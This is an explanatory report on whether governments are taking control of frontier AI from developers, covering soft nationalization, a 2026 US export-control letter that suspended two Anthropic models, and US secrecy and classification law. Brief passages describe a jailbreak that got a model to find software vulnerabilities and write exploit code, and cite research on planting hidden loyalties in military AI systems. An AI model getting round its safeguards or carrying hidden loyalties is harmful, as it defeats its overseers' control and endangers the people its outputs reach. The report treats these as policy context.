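# Signs that control of AI is passing from developers to governments and militaries

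## What it means for control of AI to pass to a government

Private companies build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Companies that train the leading general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, are called frontier developers. They train a model by using specialised chips in data centres to process vast amounts of text and other data, gradually adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. The chips and data centres are called compute.

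Private leadership of this kind is unusual for a technology with such military and economic weight. Adam Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that public money drove the discoveries behind nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The first figure leaves out military research and the second includes much besides research, but the ratio is about thirty to one, so private spending would still be much larger after a substantial adjustment.

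Governments still have reasons to want a say. Segal warns that developers understand their own systems better than regulators do, so that a sudden advance could catch a state unprepared. Security is another reason. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their weights without government help. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.)

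### Ownership and control

How much of a company a state owns does not determine how much control it has. For example, a public pension fund may hold a tenth of an airline's shares but choose neither its routes nor its chief executive. The aviation regulator holds no shares, but it can ground every aircraft by withdrawing the airline's licence.

Control, in this sense, is the final say over a decision about an AI system, whoever owns the company. Six decisions matter most:

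- what is trained;
- who sees the research and the weights;
- when a model is released, and to whom;
- what it is used for;
- where computing power goes;
- who runs the company.

When a developer and a government disagree, the one whose choice stands has the final say. An official who tests a new model and advises a delay has influence over its release, but the developer still has control if it can ignore the advice. A transfer happens when the final say over one of the six decisions passes from the developer to a government.

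Control can pass to a government on one decision while the company keeps control of the rest. In an emergency, a government might direct scarce chips to its own projects but still let the company choose its products, customers and managers. It might also put the weights under military guard while the company continues to sell access to the model.

In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War, the name the administration has used for the Department of Defense since September 2025, had a dispute that concerned only how AI is used. The company wanted to keep a veto over two military uses of its models, which The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* lists as fully autonomous lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance. The department responded by labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation for suppliers whose products might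 endanger military systems. According to Segal, it did so while Anthropic's model Claude was supporting US military operations in Iran. The designation penalizes refusal but does not by itself give the department the power to write the company's terms of use, so it is evidence of pressure on decisions about use, not proof that control over them has passed to the government.

China shows why a list of shareholders is a poor guide to who controls AI. In Segal's account, the Communist Party is clearly in command of the country's technology sector, setting long-term strategy and steering private firms towards state goals, although the firms' interests and the state's do not always coincide. Setting an industry's strategy still gives less control than having the final say on each model's release, so an observer would have to examine the six decisions separately for Chinese developers, just as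 for American ones.

### Why control might move as AI develops

One argument for expecting control of AI to pass to governments starts from what limits progress at each stage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out an early version of the sequence in 2024 in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In his account, AI systems first take over AI research and improve one another until they reach superintelligence, meaning they far surpass human ability. They then solve robotics, and automated industry expands rapidly in an "industrial explosion". *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note for Forethought, keeps the same order and adds that the industrial stage will go more slowly than the one before it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, similarly told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview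 that once AGI exists inside data centres, its influence on the world depends on physical bodies and infrastructure.

Each stage has its own scarce inputs, and different parties hold them. In the first stage, progress depends mainly on research talent and on algorithms, the methods that turn data and compute into capability, and developers have both. According to Segal, the ability to build new models and the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses are both in the companies' own laboratories. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads, so a government that took over a laboratory could lose it if the researchers resigned.

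Compute and energy are easier for a state to control. A large data centre needs land, permits and a grid connection, and cannot move abroad quickly. Its chips are subject to export rules, which the United States has used since 2022 to keep advanced chips out of China. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a president might use similar power at home under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president give national-defence orders priority over other business and direct industrial supply. By claiming most of the available chips, a president could in effect stop every large training run outside a government project without buying any developer. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without the backing of Congress or the courts.

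In the last stage, the scarce inputs include factories and, for weapons, the legal authority to use force, which only states have. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power, illustrates the difference this authority makes. A company chief who wants to command a country's armed machines has to cheat, either by planting hidden loyalties in AI systems that the military later deploys or by hacking the machines, whereas a head of state can openly press for obedient military systems as commander-in-chief.

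The claim that control will follow the scarce input from companies to states is an inference, and it has weak points. The stages overlap, since compute is already a bottleneck and companies are buying it. Many leaders of frontier developers already rely on scaling laws, the observation that a model's performance rises predictably with its size, data and compute. In a market economy, states' power over chips and power stations is mostly jurisdiction, which matters only if they choose to use it and the courts let them.

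Companies may also become powerful before governments act. Segal cites the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who says technology firms have a form of sovereignty over digital space, and adds that such firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute. A developer that reached superintelligence first might have its own weapons and be able to launch cyberattacks. RAND's scenario exercise, *AI and Geopolitics*, leaves open whether companies or governments would gain control. In one scenario, private corporations direct almost all spending on AI research and the US government buys what they invent. Another is titled "U.S. Government Takeover".

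In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast episode from January 2026, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race. If they are right that such governments have a structural advantage in building industry, competition would pull democracies towards state control in the late stages too.

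### Soft nationalization

Nationalization usually means that a state takes a company or an industry into public ownership. In 2024, Cheng and Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, argued that the United States would probably instead increase its control over private AI developers step by step as national security concerns grew, leaving ownership largely unchanged. They called this soft nationalization.

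Their case rests on three premises: private American companies lead the field, advanced AI will affect the balance of military power, and the US government treats technological superiority over rivals such as China as a top priority. They concluded that the government will want more control, but thought full public ownership would be a clumsy way to get it. Officials would fear slowing the innovation that gives the country its lead. Several of the companies were worth more than a trillion dollars each, which makes a purchase hard to finance and a seizure hard to defend in court. Lesser measures could also meet most security needs.

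Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen sets of such measures, or policy levers, in four groups. *Management and governance* ranges from monitoring and resident officials to board seats and joint projects. *Operational control* covers limits on development, customers, uses and compute. *Security and containment* covers staff clearances, secrecy rules, cybersecurity and the confinement of dangerous models. *Financial ownership and control* covers shareholdings, special taxes and profit caps. Most sets contain levers that range from mild to severe. Sorting the levers by the six decisions also shows the point at which influence becomes a transfer of control.

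| Decision | A lever that leaves the final say with the developer | A lever that gives it to the government |
|---|---|---|
| What is trained | The developer reports its large training runs | The developer needs approval before a large run starts |
| Who sees the research and weights | The developer must meet set security standards | The government classifies the research |
| When a model is released, and to whom | The developer discloses its major customers | A government agency becomes the sole distributor |
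| What it is used for | The developer reports uses and suspected misuse | The developer needs a licence for each sensitive use |
| Where computing power goes | Owners of large computing clusters register them | A central body allocates compute |
| Who runs the company | Government advisers sit alongside the leadership | The government appoints or approves key executives |

Cheng and Katzke wrote three imaginary scenarios to show how the levers might combine. In the middle one, set in 2029, American intelligence finds signs that China is developing swarms of AI-controlled drones that can fight without human direction. The US government responds by requiring clearances for key researchers, limiting the sharing of research abroad, putting government directors on company boards and requiring permits for advanced chips. No company changes owner, but by the test in the right-hand column, control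 of several decisions may have passed to the government. In the most severe scenario, set in 2035, the government buys a biotechnology start-up outright because its AI makes lethal viruses easy to design.

The main objection to this picture came from a reader who found the case against full nationalization the weakest part. The reader argued that obstacles such as market value, shareholder resistance and the American preference for private enterprise apply to a normal technology, but that a government would find a way round them if it believed superintelligence was close and would decide the fate of nations. The result would be full nationalization or something indistinguishable from it. A single state project already has advocates. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In it, the commission recommended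 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to reach AGI first.

The proposal's defenders had two answers. First, a government may want only certain kinds of control, such as over cyberweapons or China's access to technology, and have little use for the commercial side of the business. Ownership would then add little besides legal trouble. Second, officials were far less alarmed than AI researchers, and that gap might take three to five years to close. In the meantime, the government would try milder measures, even if it eventually took full control.

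Much of the disagreement is about where control of AI ends up, and the objector could accept the second answer and still be right about that. For outside observers, how quickly alarm builds matters more. If it builds slowly, governments would take a long series of visible half-measures. A single shock, such as a devastating AI-driven attack, could move a government from light regulation to full control with few steps in between for anyone to notice.

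A second criticism was that "nationalization" is the wrong word, because governments regulate most industries heavily and an ordinary contract or reporting rule isn't nationalization. Cheng and Katzke's side conceded that the label fits the milder measures badly. The test of who has the final say avoids this problem, because a developer under a reporting rule can still do as it likes once it has reported.

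### Signposts, lead time and false alarms

A signpost is an observable event or measurement that changes our estimate of how likely it is that control is passing to a state. Only some signposts appear early enough to be useful.

Suppose a tenant wonders whether her landlord is about to sell the building. In March a surveyor measures the flats. In May the landlord signs the sale at a lawyer's office, out of her sight. In June the rent demand arrives with a new name at the top. The surveyor's visit is a leading signpost, one that becomes visible before the transfer it points to, and its lead time is the two months between the visit and the sale. The rent demand is a lagging signpost, visible only after the transfer. It is much more reliable than the visit, but it comes too late if the tenant hoped to make an offer for the building herself. If the surveyor had come only to value the flats for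 insurance, and the landlord had no plan to sell, the visit would have been a false alarm, a signpost that appears although no transfer follows.

A signpost's lead time starts on the day outsiders can see the event, which may be long after it happens. For example, a government might cite national security and secretly give a developer an order months before taking control. If the public learns of the order only years later, it is a lagging signpost for everyone outside, because control has already passed.

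Many of the early signs will be false alarms, because governments do many of the same things whether or not they mean to take control. For example, the levers a government could use, according to Cheng and Katzke, include permanent liaisons inside AI laboratories, modelled on the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Such a liaison could be the first step towards state control, but the nuclear inspectors have worked for decades beside private companies that still run their own reactors.

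The same event can also confirm that control over one decision has passed to a government and warn that control over another may follow. If a government began to require its approval before any large training run, the rule would confirm that it already had the final say over training. It would also be an early warning that the government might take control of who may use the finished model.

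## Government control over model release and access

After training a model, a developer decides when to release it and who may use it. In 2026 the US government tried to influence both decisions, first through tests that companies had agreed to and later through an order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers worldwide.

### Five degrees of control

Voluntary testing gives officials the least say over a release. A government laboratory examines the model and reports what it finds, and the developer can ship anyway. Early access gives officials the model a set number of days before anyone else, so they have time to protect their own networks or object. The developer still picks the release date. Officials may also ask a developer to delay, or to begin with a few customers. If officials then approve each customer, and the developer can't sell to anyone else, the developer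 has lost the final say over access. The strongest control is a binding order, which exposes a developer to legal penalties if it ships without permission.

A government request is the hardest of these to classify because the developer may not feel free to refuse. Suppose a council officer asks a café to close early during a street festival. The owner is doing a favour if she can refuse without consequence. But if the same officer will decide next month whether to renew the café's alcohol licence, she may feel that she has no choice, and no written record will show it.

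### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests AI models for risks to national security. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, dates its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to August 2024 and reports that the centre later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the centre's parent agency.)

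By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The agreements are voluntary and transferred no decisions to the government. Officials did gain knowledge, which narrows the gap that Segal warns of. The agreements are a weak sign that control is shifting, since the first ones had been in place for almost two years before the government blocked anything. They also gave companies little protection. Anthropic spent weeks testing the safeguards of its model Fable 5 with the US government before launch, and the government still restricted the model three days after launch.

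### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives. An executive order directs federal agencies and does not by itself bind private companies.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

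The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will have the model early. The government's access comes before the partners' access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this a "preview before the preview". The public could therefore wait much longer than a month for the model.

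On paper, the order left every decision to the developer, and one clause bars reading its section on frontier models as authorizing mandatory licensing or permits. The order has no end date. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still considered it significant because it built lasting infrastructure, including the NSA's benchmarks, around a formally voluntary process.

The clause against licensing also limits only what its own section authorises. Under another clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A third preserves every power that agencies hold under existing law, and the Department of Commerce used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

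### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

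The government learned of this and turned to export controls, which let the Commerce Department require a licence before goods, software or technology go abroad. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Commerce can also confidentially notify a single company that it now needs a licence, using an "is informed" letter.

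Anthropic received such a letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Its central demand was a licence before any transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff (News Times, 2026, reprinting a Bloomberg report). According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

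The letter left Americans free to use the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, explained that the company had disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to its rivals would halt nearly all new releases.

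#### The legal authority

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds Lutnick cited for requiring a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that risk ending up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers knew of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

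It is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. A person who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no underlying technology is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

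Earlier controls were more limited. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a licence requirement for the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The Trump administration then announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one, the law firm WilmerHale reports.

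Commerce could argue that access might leak the technology itself, because a rival can put a vast number of questions to a model and train a copy on the replies, a process called distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, finds this unpersuasive. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of extraction doesn't justify controlling object code, it is hard to see why it should justify controlling a chatbot's answers.

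On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the question of whether it had the power to impose them much less urgent.

#### Whether the danger justified it

Anthropic tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported that all of them, including its small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, also found no risk beyond those other public models already posed (Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*, 2026).

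Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government's worry about foreign intelligence services a factual basis. But Commerce did little to explain its reasoning. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department for its legal authority and technical evaluations, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

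#### How the decision moved back

The government returned control to the company in stages. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to the entities listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for that model. For four days, the government controlled access to Mythos through an approved list, while Fable 5 stayed offline.

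Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. While the controls were in place, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

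Formal power over release returned to Anthropic, but the government kept some influence. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with technical staff to help test them and a share of its compute. It was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5. In the 26 June letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, Lutnick had also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

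### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partially returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, and two cheaper models. It had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand. At the government's request, it first gave access only to a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026).

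The Associated Press put the group at roughly 20 customers and described them as approved by the administration. The difference in wording matters because OpenAI kept the final say over access if it chose the partners and told officials their names, but not if officials could remove names from the list. The two arrangements look the same from outside.

OpenAI cited no legal authority for the request and evidently did not need any to comply. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken to Lutnick two days earlier, while Anthropic's best models were still offline under an order from Lutnick's department. It is reasonable to infer that this affected OpenAI's answer, though the company gave a different reason. It called the preview a short-term step and the surest route to a wide release "in the coming weeks", and said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". Since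 no order had imposed the limits, no official document would mark their end, and an observer could date the return of control only from the day OpenAI opened the model to everyone.

This case shows how much outsiders depend on companies to disclose government involvement in a release. Developers have staged their own releases since 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in steps, citing the risk of misuse. If OpenAI had not disclosed the government's request, the small preview would have looked like another cautious launch.

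### The unpublished framework

The June order's 60-day deadline for the voluntary framework fell on 1 August. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed what companies still did not know, including how the review would work and whether it was truly voluntary. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the administration met the deadline but would not reveal what was in the document or who had seen it. On 4 August, officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House, and the companies agreed to take part.

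Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from anonymous accounts gathered for Fortune in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, although one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers submit nearly finished models, and officials from several agencies review them for up to 30 days. During that time, the models are kept in high-security environments that log all access in detail, and the company's own employees face limits on using them.

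That last provision, on which employees may access an unreleased model, applies to more than release. It affects who sees the weights, and it could slow the company's internal work, since developers use their newest models for research.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. This spares their makers a review, but it also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington. Some open-weight developers fear that customers will come to prefer products with informal government approval. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that larger companies have a similar advantage because they have read rules that their smaller rivals haven't. By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News'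 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Formally, the framework leaves every release decision with the developer, since it is voluntary and rests on the June order. But outsiders cannot check how it works. In a letter to the administration on 3 August, five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked what authority officials rely on when they tell a company, formally or informally, to modify a model or face an export control. They also asked about appeals and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They called for a public framework set by statute.

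### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. On 3 December officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to set dates. CNA lists the companies in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

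By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for keeping models out of computer systems they should not enter. By 31 January 2027, the companies aim to have minimum internal standards in place and to convene an independent committee of the board to review compliance.

These deadlines don't cover release dates or customer lists. The accord moves none of the six decisions to the government, because the company hires the auditor and its own directors sit on the committee. It does make the companies publicly accountable for dates agreed with the White House, which could give officials grounds to demand more if a company misses one.

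Congress may change the current arrangement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and that their incoming leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. At the start of December, it was still unclear what form this effort would take. One existing bill, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would place oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan objects that the current arrangement buries decisions inside the national security apparatus.

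### Ordinary regulation or a change in who decides

There is a good case for treating all this as ordinary regulation. Governments have controlled exports of sensitive technology for decades, and the "is informed" letter is an established tool. The June controls lasted less than three weeks and ended after the company fixed the reported fault. Anthropic objected to the letter but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process grounded in law. The European Union has given its AI Office similar powers by statute, including to demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. Drug regulators decide whether a new medicine goes on sale, and this is not generally seen as state control of pharmaceutical companies.

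The comparison with drug regulation partly holds. A drug regulator controls one of a company's decisions in the sense that it has the final say. That kind of transfer can be ordinary when the company knows the standard in advance and can appeal. On 12 June, Anthropic had no known standard to follow and no way to appeal. It faced an unexplained letter, a new interpretation of the law and a deadline measured in minutes.

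Critics conclude that the US has acquired a licensing system without legislating for one. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, wrote in June that the country now had a licensing regime for frontier AI and didn't want to admit it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the August framework a "de facto licensing regime". RUSI describes securitisation, in which leaders recast an issue as a threat so urgent that a small circle should settle it outside normal politics. RUSI reads the letter as a reminder that a government can command what companies now offer voluntarily, and a company with a damaging security label, as Anthropic had after its dispute with the Department of War, has little leverage to refuse.

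Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the June directive proved that access to the best models is a privilege the producing country can withdraw within days, even from allies. Foreign governments drew this lesson at once, whatever the directive's legal merits, and its cancellation on 30 June did not change that.

Evidence up to December 2026 shows one real transfer of control to the government. For 18 days, the government had the final say over who could use two commercial models. Outsiders could tell within hours because the models stopped working. The GPT-5.6 preview may have been a second transfer, depending on who controlled the access list. In all other cases, the government only had access to models or gave advice, which a developer can in principle ignore.

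The critics' claim of a lasting change therefore depends on what companies do the next time officials make a request. The claim would be considerably stronger if a court ruled that model access is an export, or if the government published a control covering all models above some threshold. It would be much weaker if a developer released a model despite a request to wait and was not penalized.

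## Classification of AI research

The controls of June 2026 applied to finished models. Classification can reach the research behind a model and restrict who sees a developer's methods and weights. Officials decide who may read classified information, and anyone who passes it to an unauthorised person risks prosecution. If officials could classify a developer's training methods, they could bar the developer's own researchers from reading them.

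Three bodies of US law can make research secret: an executive order on government information, the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act. They differ most in whether they apply to work that a company funded and carried out alone.

### Executive Order 13526

President Obama signed Executive Order 13526 in December 2009, and it still governs most classification. Its text, in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets four conditions:

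- An official with "original classification authority" makes the decision. The president, the vice-president and agency heads have this authority, and other officials can receive it in writing.
- The US government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone else produce it.
- The information falls into one of eight categories. They include weapons systems, cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.
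- The official reasonably expects that unauthorised disclosure would damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The expected damage sets the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

The condition on ownership and control protects private research. The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information, or its successor, to regulate access to it. A regulator's power over a company does not appear to meet that definition. In June, for example, the Commerce Department decided who could use two of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic had originated them. A method that a developer devises alone therefore falls outside the order, even if officials think it is dangerous.

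The order also forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment, and it exempts basic research not clearly related to national security. Outsiders can do little to enforce these limits, because the order provides for challenges from people already authorised to hold the information, and outsiders cannot object to the markings on a document they never see.

Officials can, however, classify what they learn about a private model. Lennett reported that under the June 2026 order, agencies measure models' cyber abilities through a classified process. The government produces those results, so it can keep them secret even though a company owns the model. Officials may also classify a collection of harmless facts if the facts together reveal something that they do not reveal separately, such as a pattern in the tasks that different models fail. A developer could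 therefore need the government's permission to learn how its model scored, even if it kept full control of the weights.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, applies to information regardless of who owns it. Its category of Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Data leave the category only when the government removes them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone creates it, without a decision by any official.

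Read literally, the definition of Restricted Data covers a nuclear bomb design that a physicist works out on her own at home. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Constitution allows the government to enforce the category against someone who had no access to official secrets.

The Atomic Energy Act does not cover ordinary methods for training AI models, because they have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. If a model could produce a workable weapon design, its answers might be Restricted Data. It is unclear whether its weights would be too, since they contain no design that a person could read.

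AI research in general would be born secret only if Congress passed a similar law for it. That would be an unusually clear early sign, because the bill and the vote would be public before the law made anything secret.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for publishing how the invention works. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop that publication, even when the inventor has never worked for the government. According to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, the Patent Office screens every new application and sends any that may affect national security to a defence agency. If the agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order.

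A secrecy order blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. Wilful disclosure carries up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. In peacetime an order lasts a year, but the agency that requested it can have it renewed indefinitely. Inventors can claim compensation, though they must prove their losses without having been able to show the invention to customers or investors.

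The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The first controls publication that would amount to an unlawful export but otherwise permits wide use of the information. The second requires the applicant to treat the contents as classified material. The third, a general order, covers the remaining cases. The office expects about five petitions a year to rescind an order.

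Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* compiles the Patent Office's counts through fiscal year 2024, which ended that September. The 2025 figures come from a weaker source, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, an unsigned page on the site bikepaths. The page is dated June 2024, which is earlier than the data it contains. Its figures do fit the official series, since 6,471 orders plus 102 new ones minus 30 rescinded equals 6,543.

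| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year's end | New orders | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

New orders almost tripled in 2024, to 356, but none was imposed on a private inventor. The Navy sponsored 168 of them and the Air Force 113. The increase could easily be misread as a sign that the government is restricting more private technology. The number of orders on private inventors is more relevant to a transfer of control, and it has stayed below 30 a year with no clear trend.

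The counts also do not show how many orders concern AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government has not released its current criteria. Nestor (2026), in the law review article *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, found that the most recent readable list of sensitive subjects dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats.

Nestor also doubts that the patent secrecy system works well or is constitutional. US patent law lets inventors publish first and apply within a limited period, so a secrecy order may come after the information is public. An order may also be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. Courts have had few chances to decide this question because few orders are issued to private inventors, and those who receive one struggle to get a case heard.

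### One training method under all three laws

Suppose a developer with no government contract finds a way to train models with half the usual compute and keeps it secret. Officials cannot classify the method under Executive Order 13526, because the government did not produce it and does not own or control it. The Atomic Energy Act does not apply either. The government could impose a secrecy order only if the company applied for a patent, and the company might prefer to keep the method as a trade secret, because a patent would reveal it to rivals.

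Suppose the Department of War pays the company to adapt the method for a model that plans drone missions. The original method still belongs to the company because it predates the contract. But the company produces the adaptations and test results for the government, so officials can classify them.

In practice the company's own staff would do much of the marking. The department would give them a classification guide, which lists the kinds of information that are classified and at what level. Staff who apply a guide do not need original classification authority. If they produce something that the guide does not cover but that seems to need protection, they must protect it and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The government could order that a patent application containing the classified details be treated as classified material. The rules on Restricted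 Data would apply only if the work involved nuclear weapons or materials.

A company that signs a classified contract gives the government the final say over who sees the work. This transfer of control is limited, and the company agrees to it. The limit may be hard to maintain, however, because researchers who know both the original method and the secret version may find it safer to publish nothing on the subject. A small contract could then keep more research unpublished than it formally covers.

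### What an outsider could see

A military contract is often the earliest sign that research results may be kept secret, because it is usually announced before the research begins. The Department of War announces large awards, although the notice may describe the work in a single vague sentence. These contracts are often false alarms for any broader change, because many companies have run classified divisions alongside open commercial ones for decades.

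Public references to classified documents are also useful evidence. Under Executive Order 13526, officials should put classified information in a separate addendum, where practicable, when it makes up a small part of an otherwise unclassified document. A public AI policy that mentions a classified annex therefore shows that classified material exists and roughly what it concerns.

A classification guide devoted to AI training methods would be stronger evidence, since agencies write guides so that staff can classify many documents consistently. Outsiders might not see the guide. Agencies must periodically review their guidance and release an unclassified report on the results, but that report could appear years later.

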